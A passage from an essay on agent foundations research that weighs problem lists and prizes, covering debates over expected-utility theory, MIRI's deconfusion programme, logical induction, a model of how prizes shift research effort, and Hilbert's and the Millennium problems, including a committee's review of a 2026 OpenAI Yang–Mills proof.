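The list has much less on the problem of an agent inside its world. Wyeth says work on this problem is too exploratory for a list of explicit mathematical problems, and proposes only an experiment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to fill part of this gap by stating the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI and proving that they occur. The best known is the anvil problem. AIXI reasons as though it stood outside its world,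 so it may not understand that a falling anvil would destroy it. Wyeth thinks nobody has convincingly argued that a practical approximation of AIXI would make this mistake. A precise statement of the claim would let the two sides settle it with a proof.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is more ambitious than Wyeth and wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. A later review of the agenda, apparently by Kosoy, reports more "shovel-ready open problems than researchers". One of these problems, a conjecture about how far an agent's optimal behaviour determines its utility function, was soon refuted. A reader raised the example of an AI system that plays Go, whose winning strategy shouldn't change if some weird position is worth −1.01 to it instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was obviously false and suggested ways to fix it. A prize for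 settling that exact statement would have rewarded the reader's counterexample, but Kosoy wanted to find the right statement.

### A paradigm with anomalies

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Wyeth's post that Wyeth had misdescribed the people who say they are confused. Ngo thinks they mean that the field's paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, has enough anomalies and limitations to suggest that a much better one exists, not that the field has no paradigm. He thinks researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues. The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten could be one such anomaly. If physicists before Einstein had said they were confused about space and time, somebody could have replied that many equations used those concepts and made accurate predictions, or that the physicists should work only on confusions that affected practical problems.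 Ngo thinks both replies would have been mistaken, and that Wyeth was making the same mistakes.

Wyeth answered that expected-utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents. Real agents are bounded in time and memory, and Wyeth sees no reason in advance to expect an elegant theory of them. Researchers may need different paradigms for different aspects of agency, with some general principles in common, and the process may never end. Wyeth also thought the Einstein example supported the other side, because special relativity grew out of a specific problem, that observers moving at different constant speeds all measure the same speed of light. In any case, Wyeth said, making AI safe is an engineering problem, more like landing a person on the moon than inventing relativity.

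Ngo conceded that the argument relied on there being a clean new paradigm for bounded agents, and hadn't previously seen this as the main point of disagreement. Another commenter argued that we should expect one because a full theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the limit on their resources goes to infinity, much as relativity agrees with Newton at low speeds. Wyeth replied that this is a test for a clean theory but doesn't show that one exists. Wyeth is right about the logic, and the other commenter said that they were really disagreeing about prior expectations. The same commenter accepted the comparison with the moon landing but thought that AI safety had only got about as far as Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, which was published in 1903, sixty-six years before the first moon landing.

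Expected-utility maximisation isn't obviously a paradigm the field shares either. Altair's working definition of an agent refers to it, and Demski and Garrabrant explain the problems of embedded agents largely as ways it breaks down. But a researcher called Edward, commenting on SJ's *Agency is not a natural kind*, reported having no trouble getting the central points across in talks on agency that didn't mention the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Edward thinks those axioms are about rationality, not agency. Most people in the field seem to know expected-utility maximisation and argue with it, but fewer build on it.

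This may be enough for problem lists. Anomalies in a precise theory are fairly easy to state precisely, so Ngo's view, like Wyeth's, allows exact problems now. The two could agree on many entries, since a proof that AIXI fails in a particular way would be useful to both. They would disagree about which answers to accept, because Wyeth would be happy with a repair inside the framework, while Ngo hopes for something that changes many parts of it at once. Prize terms that require an expected-utility maximiser would exclude the kind of answer Ngo hopes for, just as terms requiring Newton's laws would have excluded Einstein's account of Mercury.

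### Whether agency is like computation

Altair's anonymous critic also thought that the comparison with Turing suffered from a selection effect. People hear about the pieces of abstract mathematics that later proved useful, because those make good stories, but not about the great majority, which never find a use. Computation is an intuitive idea that happened to have a simple and exact formal definition, and the critic suspects that it may be "sort of a one-off". Other ideas that seem just as clear have proved hard to formalize, and some may not refer to any one thing. Anyone who compares agency to computation assumes that agency also has a simple and exact definition, which is the point in dispute.

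A commenter called aysja replied that most experiments are forgotten too. Base rates also leave out how much the successes are worth. Aysja credits first-principles thinking with a very large share of scientific progress, including Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material is an irregular crystal. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them in experiments and threw out the mistaken ones.

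Aysja's point is a good reason to fund some work with a low chance of success, but it does little to show that agency in particular has a neat theory. Better evidence would be convergence like that after Turing's paper, when definitions from different starting points proved equivalent. Agency has nothing comparable yet. A commenter on SJ's post thought that the ethical, financial and psychological senses of "agent" don't refer to a single concept. A commenter on Wyeth's post asked whether theory could rule out that physics itself is an agent, optimising for the paths of least action that physical systems follow.

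Another reader there gave Wyeth a list of about twenty possible agents. Wyeth counted a nematode worm and the company Amazon as agents but not evolution, called a thermostat a very weak agent at most, and said it is only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent. Wyeth sees agents as a cluster of things that learn and plan, with no sharp natural definition, and thinks safety research mostly doesn't need one. So Wyeth thinks that the field knows a lot about agency but that a single neat theory of it may not exist.

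SJ reaches a similar view from the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a useful summary of other facts and can break down in unusual cases. SJ thinks agency summarises facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions, and that this summary works well between humans but may mislead people about AI systems. Edward replied that SJ hadn't said what a natural kind is, and that on one common view agency qualifies as much as various biological concepts do. Another commenter argued that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce agents, which makes the concept fairly natural, although the simple picture of a utility maximiser is a drastic idealisation.

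Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to Altair, suggested that the theory might end up looking like the study of complex systems. Researchers in that field prove some neat results, but they have to observe and simulate much of the behaviour. Sometimes a surprising measurement comes first. Kleiber's law, for example, is the observation that an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body. If agency is like that, Altair will need some experiments after all.

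The anonymous critic quoted an old comment in which Ngo warned against reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics, since people who try that in a field like sociology can spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo replied in the thread, rejecting that earlier view and saying that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

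If the doubters are right, some entries on the field's lists have no solution. "Find the correct definition of agency" would be like Kuhn's jigsaw with pieces from two boxes. It would also be worse than a false conjecture, because nobody can produce a counterexample to a request for a definition, whereas a reader could show that Kosoy's conjecture was false. A prize for a definition could stay open indefinitely, and researchers couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or had no solution. Questions about precisely defined objects, such as natural latents or programs that halt, don't depend on agency being one thing. Wentworth's conjecture about agent-like structure is somewhere in between. It could be disproved, but only by a proof that covers every plausible mathematical framework, and if agency has no neat theory, it may be impossible to say which frameworks are plausible.

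## The argument that finding the right question is the main contribution

If some entries on the field's lists have no solution, and others use terms that researchers may later replace, then perhaps the real work in agent foundations is finding better questions, and money for answers is going to the wrong place. Set out in full, the argument is:

- (P1) The main obstacle in the field is that researchers don't know what to ask.
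- (P2) Once somebody has stated a question precisely, most of the valuable work is done.
- (P3) Problem lists and prizes reward only answers to questions that somebody has already stated.
- (Conclusion) So lists and prizes miss the field's main contribution.

The conclusion follows from the premises. MIRI's writings are the main support for the argument's claims about questions. The claim about rewards concerns incentives, which economists have studied in other kinds of work.

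### Not knowing what to ask

In a 2018 research update from MIRI, Nate Soares explains deconfusion with a story about learning to think about infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity, though he was a worse mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had worked out the concepts and people can pass concepts on.

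The update also uses AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo reasons about a Go board, so nobody needs to worry that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. One possible answer is that the system must contain a small representation of the whole of reality, but this leaves unexplained why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares thinks these questions are probably confused too, and uses them only to point towards something nobody can yet name. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle," according to the update, and MIRI could not yet do this for the alignment problem.

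Some of the confusion may be verbal. When Rob Bensinger (2018) posted the update to LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, a commenter, John Maxwell, explained in one paragraph, without mathematics, that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning it usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two had much in common.

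MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for deconfusion by analogy in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue on MIRI's website. It takes place in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newtonian mechanics. One character, Alfonso, thinks a pilot could reach the moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and steering. Beth, a mathematician, replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky, and that a rocket pointed at the moon won't get there.

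Beth's institute works on simpler problems. The "tiling positions" problem is to fire a ball from an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it keeps circling the Earth without hitting the ground. The "logical undiscreteness" problem is to get from a formula for acceleration to a formula for position, which is integration. The names are jokes about two of MIRI's own topics, tiling agents and logical uncertainty. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but she thinks anyone who could plot a course to the moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it.

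With Newton's mechanics the problem is easy. A ball moving at speed v round a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Close to the ground, gravity provides an acceleration g, so the ball must leave the cannon horizontally at

v = √(gr),

or about 7.9 kilometres a second.

The dialogue shows how a field could lack its basic concepts without noticing, but it is an odd source for a case against stating problems, because Beth makes progress by stating them. She says the institute sticks to "well-defined mathematical questions that are likely to have actual answers". A prize for the cannonball problem would have paid somebody to work out a good part of mechanics. However, Beth admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions are important, so a sponsor could easily have chosen a different problem and learned nothing about the moon.

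### Doubts about whether the confusion matters

An analogy can't show that AI researchers are in Beth's position. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics would have been useful for a first trip to the moon, but notes that it would not have been enough, since there were many other problems to solve.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the more direct objections. Ngo thinks that other research, including work on machine learning safety, also clears up confusion. Rohin Shah thinks there are too many steps between MIRI's theories and a working AI system. In Rice and Manheim's terms, people can build two or more further levels on a precise theory, as in physics, but at most one on an imprecise theory, which is more like a locally useful analogy. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain imprecise. Paul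 Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case nobody will find a precise theory. Daniel Dewey, a former program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI, which is very close to this kind of research, doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

Demski doesn't believe there is a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence to be found. Demski works on agent foundations because of a confusion that remains even after accepting this, and because AI safety "seems fairly hopeless while still so radically confused". This answers Christiano's objection, since people can become less confused about something messy. But Shah can agree that people are confused about agency and still doubt that removing the confusion would make any AI system safer.

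MIRI concedes in its update that people don't need coherent concepts to build a general AI, since evolution produced human minds without any model of what it was doing. So the dispute is about whether people can build one safely while confused. Neither side has much evidence beyond analogies and impressions of how research works.

The premise that researchers don't yet know what to ask is false for some parts of the field's own theory and true for others. Kosoy reports having more open problems than researchers, so that agenda lacks mathematicians, not questions. Wyeth left most of the problem of embedded agents off a list of mathematical problems because work on it was too exploratory, and there researchers don't yet know what to ask.

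### The problem of logical uncertainty

Rice and Manheim quote a 2016 remark by Yudkowsky that comes close to saying that stating a question precisely is most of the work. Yudkowsky thought this research would do the most good by stating problems so crisply that other people could see they were unsolved, with the simpler abstract features of a solution coming second. The best test of this view in agent foundations is a problem that MIRI listed in 2014 and that had a partial solution by 2016.

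The problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, you could work out the 87,653rd digit of π by calculation, but until you do, you are uncertain about something that logic already settles. This differs from uncertainty about a coin toss you didn't see, because thinking won't tell you how the coin landed.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a truth of arithmetic. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

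Soares and Fallenstein hoped that the open problems in their agenda would guide researchers who wanted to start work on alignment. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe the lack of a clear standard for a satisfactory solution as a major obstacle. People had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects seventeen such properties. For example, the method should be computable. Of the statements it considers 30 per cent likely, about 30 per cent should be true. If it can't predict the digits of π, it should give each distant digit a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

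No method can have all seventeen properties at once. A computable method that becomes logically consistent in the limit cannot also become certain of every true general law about the whole numbers as it checks more examples. A sponsor who offered a prize in 2014 for a method with every property on the list would unknowingly have been asking for the impossible.

### The criterion

The paper's solution begins with a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders look at the prices and place orders to buy or sell.

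Let Tᵢ be a trader's order on day i, including the cash spent or received. After n days the trader holds

H(n) = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

These holdings have a possible value for each outcome that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains at limited risk, meaning that these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

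Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover lists the statement on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that could still be worthless, judging only by what the prover has listed, and that is the most the trader ever has at risk. From day 10 every share is worth a dollar, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and keeps gaining.

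A trader can also exploit bad prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the theorem prover will show that at least one of two statements is true, but can never prove either alone. A trader buys ten shares of each, one at 20 cents and the other at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the prover shows that at least one is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its order for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, states the criterion in one sentence and calls logical induction a partial solution.

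Much follows from that sentence. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program on input n proves that its output for n is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far longer than n days. If the market's day-n price for the n-th of these statements kept falling noticeably below a dollar, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. That would be an exploit, so the day-n price must approach a dollar as n grows, even if the proofs arrive much later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties in the same way, by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

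### The construction

A criterion is no use if nothing can meet it, so the paper also constructs a market that does.

- For any single trading strategy, a program can find prices at which the strategy makes at most a tiny profit. If a trader buys a share when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, then at some price in between the trader does neither.
- The program lists all the efficient traders. It gives each one a series of fixed budgets, gives less weight to those further down the list, and adds their orders together to form one large trading firm. If any of the traders could exploit the market, so could the firm.
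- Each day the program sets prices at which the firm makes almost nothing. The firm therefore never exploits the market, and so neither does any efficient trader.

The first of these steps would fail without a restriction on traders. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. So the definition of a trader allows only strategies that vary continuously with prices, without sudden jumps from buying to selling.

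### How the credit divides

Much of the paper's contribution is the criterion itself. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have just two of the seventeen properties, computability and resistance to exploitation. Ten more follow from the criterion, so they hold for any market that meets it, however it works. The construction fills nine of the paper's more than 120 pages, and most of the rest is about what the criterion implies.

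A loose version of the question had been around for decades. Philosophers already used "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss, to argue that rational people must obey the laws of probability. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. In 2013 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the answer would have to involve how long computations take. But people couldn't prove much about the question until somebody wrote down an exact version, which supports Yudkowsky's view of the value of crisp statements.

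But a plausible proposal can turn out to be impossible for any program to satisfy, as the earlier one by Hutter and colleagues did. Until Garrabrant and colleagues had their construction, nobody could rule out that their criterion had the same problem. If it had, the theorems about markets that meet the criterion would not have applied to any market a program could compute.

The question and the answer also depended on each other. The definition of a trader, which is part of the question, includes the continuity condition because the market would otherwise have no stable prices. Someone who wrote down the criterion without thinking about how to build the market would probably have left out the condition and posed an impossible problem. A sponsor in 2014 could not have offered a prize for exactly this theorem without already knowing a good part of the proof.

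Stating the question precisely was a large share of the work on logical induction, but nobody can say whether it was most of the work, because the researchers didn't do it separately from finding the answer. In mathematics the two steps are often separate. Fermat's last theorem, which takes one line to state, was proved only after more than 350 years.

Solving part of the problem also left clearer questions. The algorithm is far too slow to use. No program can calculate, in general, how long to wait before the price of a provable statement gets close to a dollar, because such a program would also let us decide which statements are provable. The algorithm can't direct its computation toward the statements that matter for a decision. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, and the agent choosing between five and ten dollars needs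 those answers. MIRI's 2018 update called logical inductors an interesting hint about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics works and "not a full answer".

### Famous examples of deconfusion

MIRI's update supports its case for deconfusion with historical examples. Besides Cantor, it cites Michael Faraday, whose understanding of electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell expressed it in a few equations. It also cites Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus long before anyone had made it teachable. Advocates of agent foundations often add Turing's definition of computation.

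People remember these examples because they all succeeded. Many others must have tried to clarify a concept and either failed or clarified one that turned out not to matter. Without knowing how many, we can't tell from Cantor and Maxwell how likely a new attempt is to succeed.

The examples are also consistent with confused people doing valuable work. Faraday made his discoveries without Maxwell's equations, and Maxwell needed those discoveries. Archimedes solved problems without a general theory. Cantor came to infinite sets while working on a problem about trigonometric series, and Turing came to his definition through the *Entscheidungsproblem*. In each case, people had solid results or a stated problem to work from before the concepts became clear.

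MIRI's 2014 agenda is a fairer sample, though a small one, because nobody chose its problems with hindsight. By 2018 MIRI had produced logical induction and some smaller results. Soares also reported stumbling on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how an agent can trust successors like itself, while concentrating on new lines of research. That is respectable progress for a few people over four years, but most of the agenda remained open. *Deconfusion*, an entry in Dovetail's research wiki, describes researchers with strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, and says that the work "hasn't succeeded yet" because they are still very confused.

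### Paying for one task out of two

A problem list doesn't pay anyone, although solving a listed problem can help with jobs and grants. Prizes in general can go to questions as well as answers. "Embedded Agency", which mostly sets out questions, won a prize. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who didn't see himself as the kind of student who wins competitions, won the Fields Medal in 1966, in large part for new ways of setting up whole subjects. In a memoir that a reader quoted under Bensinger's post, he recalled that most of his more brilliant contemporaries had done "often beautiful things in a context that was already set out before them" and had not left a very profound mark on mathematics.

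Both were awards for finished work. The claim is much closer to the truth for a target prize with fixed wording, and economists have a model of how such a prize affects the work it doesn't pay for. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for those tasks may draw effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be better than paying for results, even if the employer measures those results perfectly.

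For example, suppose a researcher has ten hours a week and spends p hours trying to prove a stated conjecture and r hours looking for a better formulation of it. Each task gets less interesting the longer it goes on, so that after t hours, more work on it is worth 10 − t points an hour to the researcher. Without a prize, the researcher spends five hours on each task, because the two are then equally interesting.

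Now a sponsor offers a prize for a proof, which makes each hour of proving worth an extra w points on average. The researcher moves time across until

10 − p + w = 10 − r.

Since p + r = 10, this gives p = 5 + w/2. Under a prize with w = 4, the researcher spends seven hours proving and three reformulating. With w = 10, the researcher doesn't reformulate at all.

The harm this does depends on how much the hours are worth to the field. Suppose their value is p × r, since a proof of the wrong statement is worth little, and so is a good statement that nobody works on. The even split is then worth 25, the small prize reduces that to 21, and the large prize reduces it to 0. If better questions matter more, say because the value is p × r², the small prize roughly halves it, from 125 to 63. So the truer it is that finding precise questions is most of the work, the more harm a narrow prize does.

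The result changes if the researcher already prefers reformulating. Suppose proving is worth only 4 − p points an hour. Without a prize, this researcher spends two hours proving and eight reformulating, for a value p × r of 16. A prize with w = 6 changes the split to five hours each and raises the value to 25. Agent foundations attracts people who enjoy looking for definitions, so this may be the more realistic case for some of them, but a sponsor would have to know the researchers to tell which case applies.

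The result also changes if a proof needs the reformulation. Suppose the prize allows any reasonable definitions, and the chance of winning is proportional to p × r, the effort spent on proving times the effort spent on reformulating. Splitting effort evenly then gives the best chance of winning, so a bigger prize doesn't draw anyone away from reformulating. Kwa's bounty, which paid for a statement and its proof together, worked roughly this way. Entries under such rules are hard to judge.

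The model leaves out newcomers to the field. It fixes the researcher's week at ten hours, but a prize may attract people who would not otherwise work in the field, and their work on the prize problem would take no time away from reformulating. In a field with a few dozen active researchers, adding newcomers could matter more than how each existing researcher divides the week.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

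*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) provides some evidence about newcomers. It covers 405 scientific prizes, which juries awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin, Ma and Uzzi linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, and found 11,539 of these topics in 19 disciplines.

One might expect a prize to help a topic by making it look important, or to hurt it by suggesting that the best work is done. Earlier studies had found that winners themselves tend to move on to new topics. To find out what everyone else does, Jin and colleagues matched each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that had won no prize. For the ten years before the prize, the matched topics had to have grown at the same rate on six measures. The researchers then compared growth afterwards.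 If Y is the prizewinning topic's figure in some year and M is the average for its matches, the gap is

Δ = log(Y) − log(M).

For the number of papers, Δ was 0.335 after ten years, which means that prizewinning topics were producing about 40 per cent more papers than their matches. They were also ahead on the other five measures:

| Measure | Lead over matched topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 39.8% |
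| Citations | 32.6% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25.0% |
| Scientists continuing to publish on the topic | 54.8% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 36.7% |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47.4% |

The gap opened in the year after the prize. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first scientific paper. The growth was widespread, with 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrowing their own five matched topics. Research grants didn't seem to explain it, since funding was about the same before and after the prize for 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

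Growth was greater when the prize was for recent work or specific to one discipline. Money made less difference. Prizes that included money predicted 1.9 per cent more growth in citations, compared with 5.3 per cent more for prizes specific to one discipline.

Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. Matching on ten years of growth rules out the simplest explanation, that juries choose topics already growing faster, but juries may still be recognising topics that are about to start growing faster, since recognising promising work is part of their job.

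These results also apply poorly to agent foundations. The prizes mostly honoured people for work they had already done, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of promising money in advance for a theorem. A topic had to be established enough for one person to have written ten papers on it, which excludes new questions. More papers and more people working on a topic also don't necessarily mean that it is better understood.

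Still, the results suggest that prizes can do more than reward past work. If an award for finished work does draw people to a topic, an award for a well-chosen question could draw people to answer it. The newcomers may also bring their own questions, because newcomers to the topics that grew most after a prize came from a wider range of backgrounds than newcomers to matched topics.

### A weaker argument

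All three premises are too strong. In some parts of agent foundations, including the theory of embedded agents, the main obstacle is not knowing what to ask. A precise statement of a problem can be a large part of a contribution, but researchers often reach it by working on the answer, and it may be worthless until someone shows that an answer exists. Target prizes with fixed wording reward answers to that wording and can draw researchers away from improving it, though awards for past work and prizes with looser terms needn't do so.

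These support only the conclusion that a sponsor shouldn't rely on fixed target prizes in the parts of the field where the questions are still unclear. They don't support the original conclusion, which covered lists and prizes of every kind. A list can even help people find a better question. Logical uncertainty was on MIRI's list before anyone could say what would count as solving it, and the people who worked on it developed a criterion.

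## What stated problems have been worth in mathematics

MIRI's list dates only from 2014, so it can't show what a list is worth in the long run. Mathematicians have worked from David Hilbert's list for much longer. He discussed ten open problems at a congress in Paris in August 1900 and published twenty-three. He thought a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person you meet in the street, and hard enough to tempt people without being out of reach. He told his audience that every definite mathematical problem can be settled, if only by a proof that a solution is impossible. That gave them something like the assurance Kuhn's puzzle-solvers need.

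Hilbert's list of problems carried no prize money. The reward for solving one was reputation, and Hermann Weyl later said that anyone who did so had joined the "honours class" of mathematicians.

The problems on Hilbert's list were about as uneven as MIRI's. The third was whether two pyramids with equal bases and heights can always be cut into matching pieces. Hilbert's student Max Dehn soon proved that some can't. To do so, he invented a quantity, calculated from a solid's edges and angles, that stays the same when the solid is cut up and reassembled. The first problem was whether there is a size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms can't settle it, and mathematicians still disagree about whether this counts as an answer. The sixth was to find axioms for physics, and the last was little more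 than encouragement to work on the calculus of variations. These vague entries did little harm because nobody had to decide whether they had been solved, as a sponsor offering a prize for each would have had to.

### The Entscheidungsproblem

Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a process that tells, in finitely many steps, whether an equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution in whole numbers. He didn't define "process", and in 1900 nobody saw a need to. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed a more general version in a textbook of logic. The sentence "if there is one person whom everybody likes, then everybody likes someone" is valid, meaning that it holds whoever the people are and whatever "likes" means. Its converse, "if everybody likes someone, then there is one person whom everybody likes", is not valid. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure to tell whether any given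 formula of this kind is valid, and called this the main problem of mathematical logic.

In 1929 Gödel supplied half of a decision procedure by proving that every valid formula has a proof. One can therefore generate all possible proofs in order until the right one appears. But if the formula isn't valid, the search never ends, and someone running it can't tell at any point whether a proof is still to come.

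Logicians had full procedures for deciding some special kinds of formula, and they could recognize these as procedures without defining the term. Proving that no procedure works for all formulas required a definition, and two people supplied one in 1936. Alonzo Church, who published first, identified the calculable functions with those expressible in the lambda calculus, a notation he had invented, and proved that no such function solves the decision problem. Gödel had found this identification unconvincing when Church suggested it to him.

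Alan Turing, who was 23 and had heard about the problem in Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge, started from a clerk with pencil and paper. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can be in only finitely many states of mind, and sees only a limited stretch of paper at once. A Turing machine does the same with a tape and a finite table of instructions. Gödel accepted this definition. In modern terms, the rest of the argument is short:

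- A machine's table is a finite text, so a machine can read another machine's table, or its own. Turing described a universal machine that carries out whatever table it reads.
- Suppose a machine H could always tell whether a given machine will halt on a given text. Build a machine C that reads a table, uses H to find out whether that machine halts when fed its own table, and then does the opposite.
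- Fed its own table, C halts exactly if it doesn't halt. So H can't exist.
- For any machine and any text, one can write a formula that is valid exactly if the machine halts on that text. A procedure for Hilbert and Ackermann's problem would therefore give us H, so there is no such procedure.

The answer was just "no", but the definition and the universal machine, which nobody had asked for, became the foundation of computer science. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, used the same notion of a procedure to prove that Hilbert's tenth problem is also unsolvable.

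A target prize would have worked badly here. If its terms had required a procedure, neither Church nor Turing would have qualified. If they had also allowed a proof that no procedure exists, the money would probably have gone to Church, though Turing's definition persuaded Gödel.

The case gives evidence both for and against premise P2, that most of the valuable work is done once somebody has stated a question precisely. Hilbert and Ackermann left one term in their question undefined, and most of the value came from defining it. A supporter of P2 can say that defining the term only finished stating the question. That seems fair, but Church and Turing defined it because they were trying to answer the question.

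### Yang–Mills and the right theorem

On 24 May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, promised a million dollars for each of seven problems, with no time limit. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles collected the official descriptions in *The Millennium Prize Problems*. These are target prizes, since under the institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* only a complete solution to a problem as officially described is eligible. At least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally have accepted the solution. The institute judges the solution at its sole discretion.

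One of the seven concerns a theory that physicists were already using. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every force except gravity. Physicists get predictions from it with well-tested approximations and simulations. But nobody had shown that the full quantum theory, without the approximations, makes mathematical sense. The official description, by Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, has several requirements:

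- The theory must exist in four-dimensional space-time for every "compact simple gauge group", the kind of symmetry that distinguishes one Yang–Mills theory from another. It must also be non-trivial, so that it isn't just a theory of particles that ignore one another.
- It must satisfy axioms at least as strong as some published in the 1960s and 1970s. These require, among other things, that the theory respect special relativity, have a state of lowest energy, and not let measurements affect each other faster than light.
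- At short distances its predictions should agree with those physicists already calculate.
- It must have a "mass gap": for some Δ > 0, every state other than the one of lowest energy has at least Δ more energy.

The Yang–Mills problem is closer to a request for a theory than to a conjecture, since nobody can write "the quantum Yang–Mills theory exists" as a formula until someone has said which object would count as the theory. In *Yang-Mills Exists*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) recalls an area full of assumptions and objections to them, and expected that solving the problem would partly mean persuading people that a particular approach was adequate. The prize had also drawn few people to the problem. Most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the problem looked too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. This poor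 response to a million dollars and more than 25 years of publicity is a reason to doubt that a target prize would bring many newcomers into a small field.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory in four dimensions. The mass gap is still open. OpenAI showed the proof only to a committee of five, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem. Linford (2026) reported on 12 November, in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, that the committee had affirmed the version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The written version ran to 1,147 pages.

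*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is the committee's account of its work and the most useful document here for anyone drafting prize terms. Douglas and colleagues write that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

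So a statement can be completely formal, with a computer-checked proof, and still not be the statement people wanted. Jaffe helped write the problem in 2000, but in 2026 he and four other experts still had to work out what would count as solving it. They took only about a month, but they had a candidate answer in front of them, which probably made the task much easier than doing it in advance.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

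The Navier–Stokes prize looks much safer, because the problem is about an equation that everybody agrees on. If u is the velocity of a fluid at each point and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force such as gravity, then

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup.

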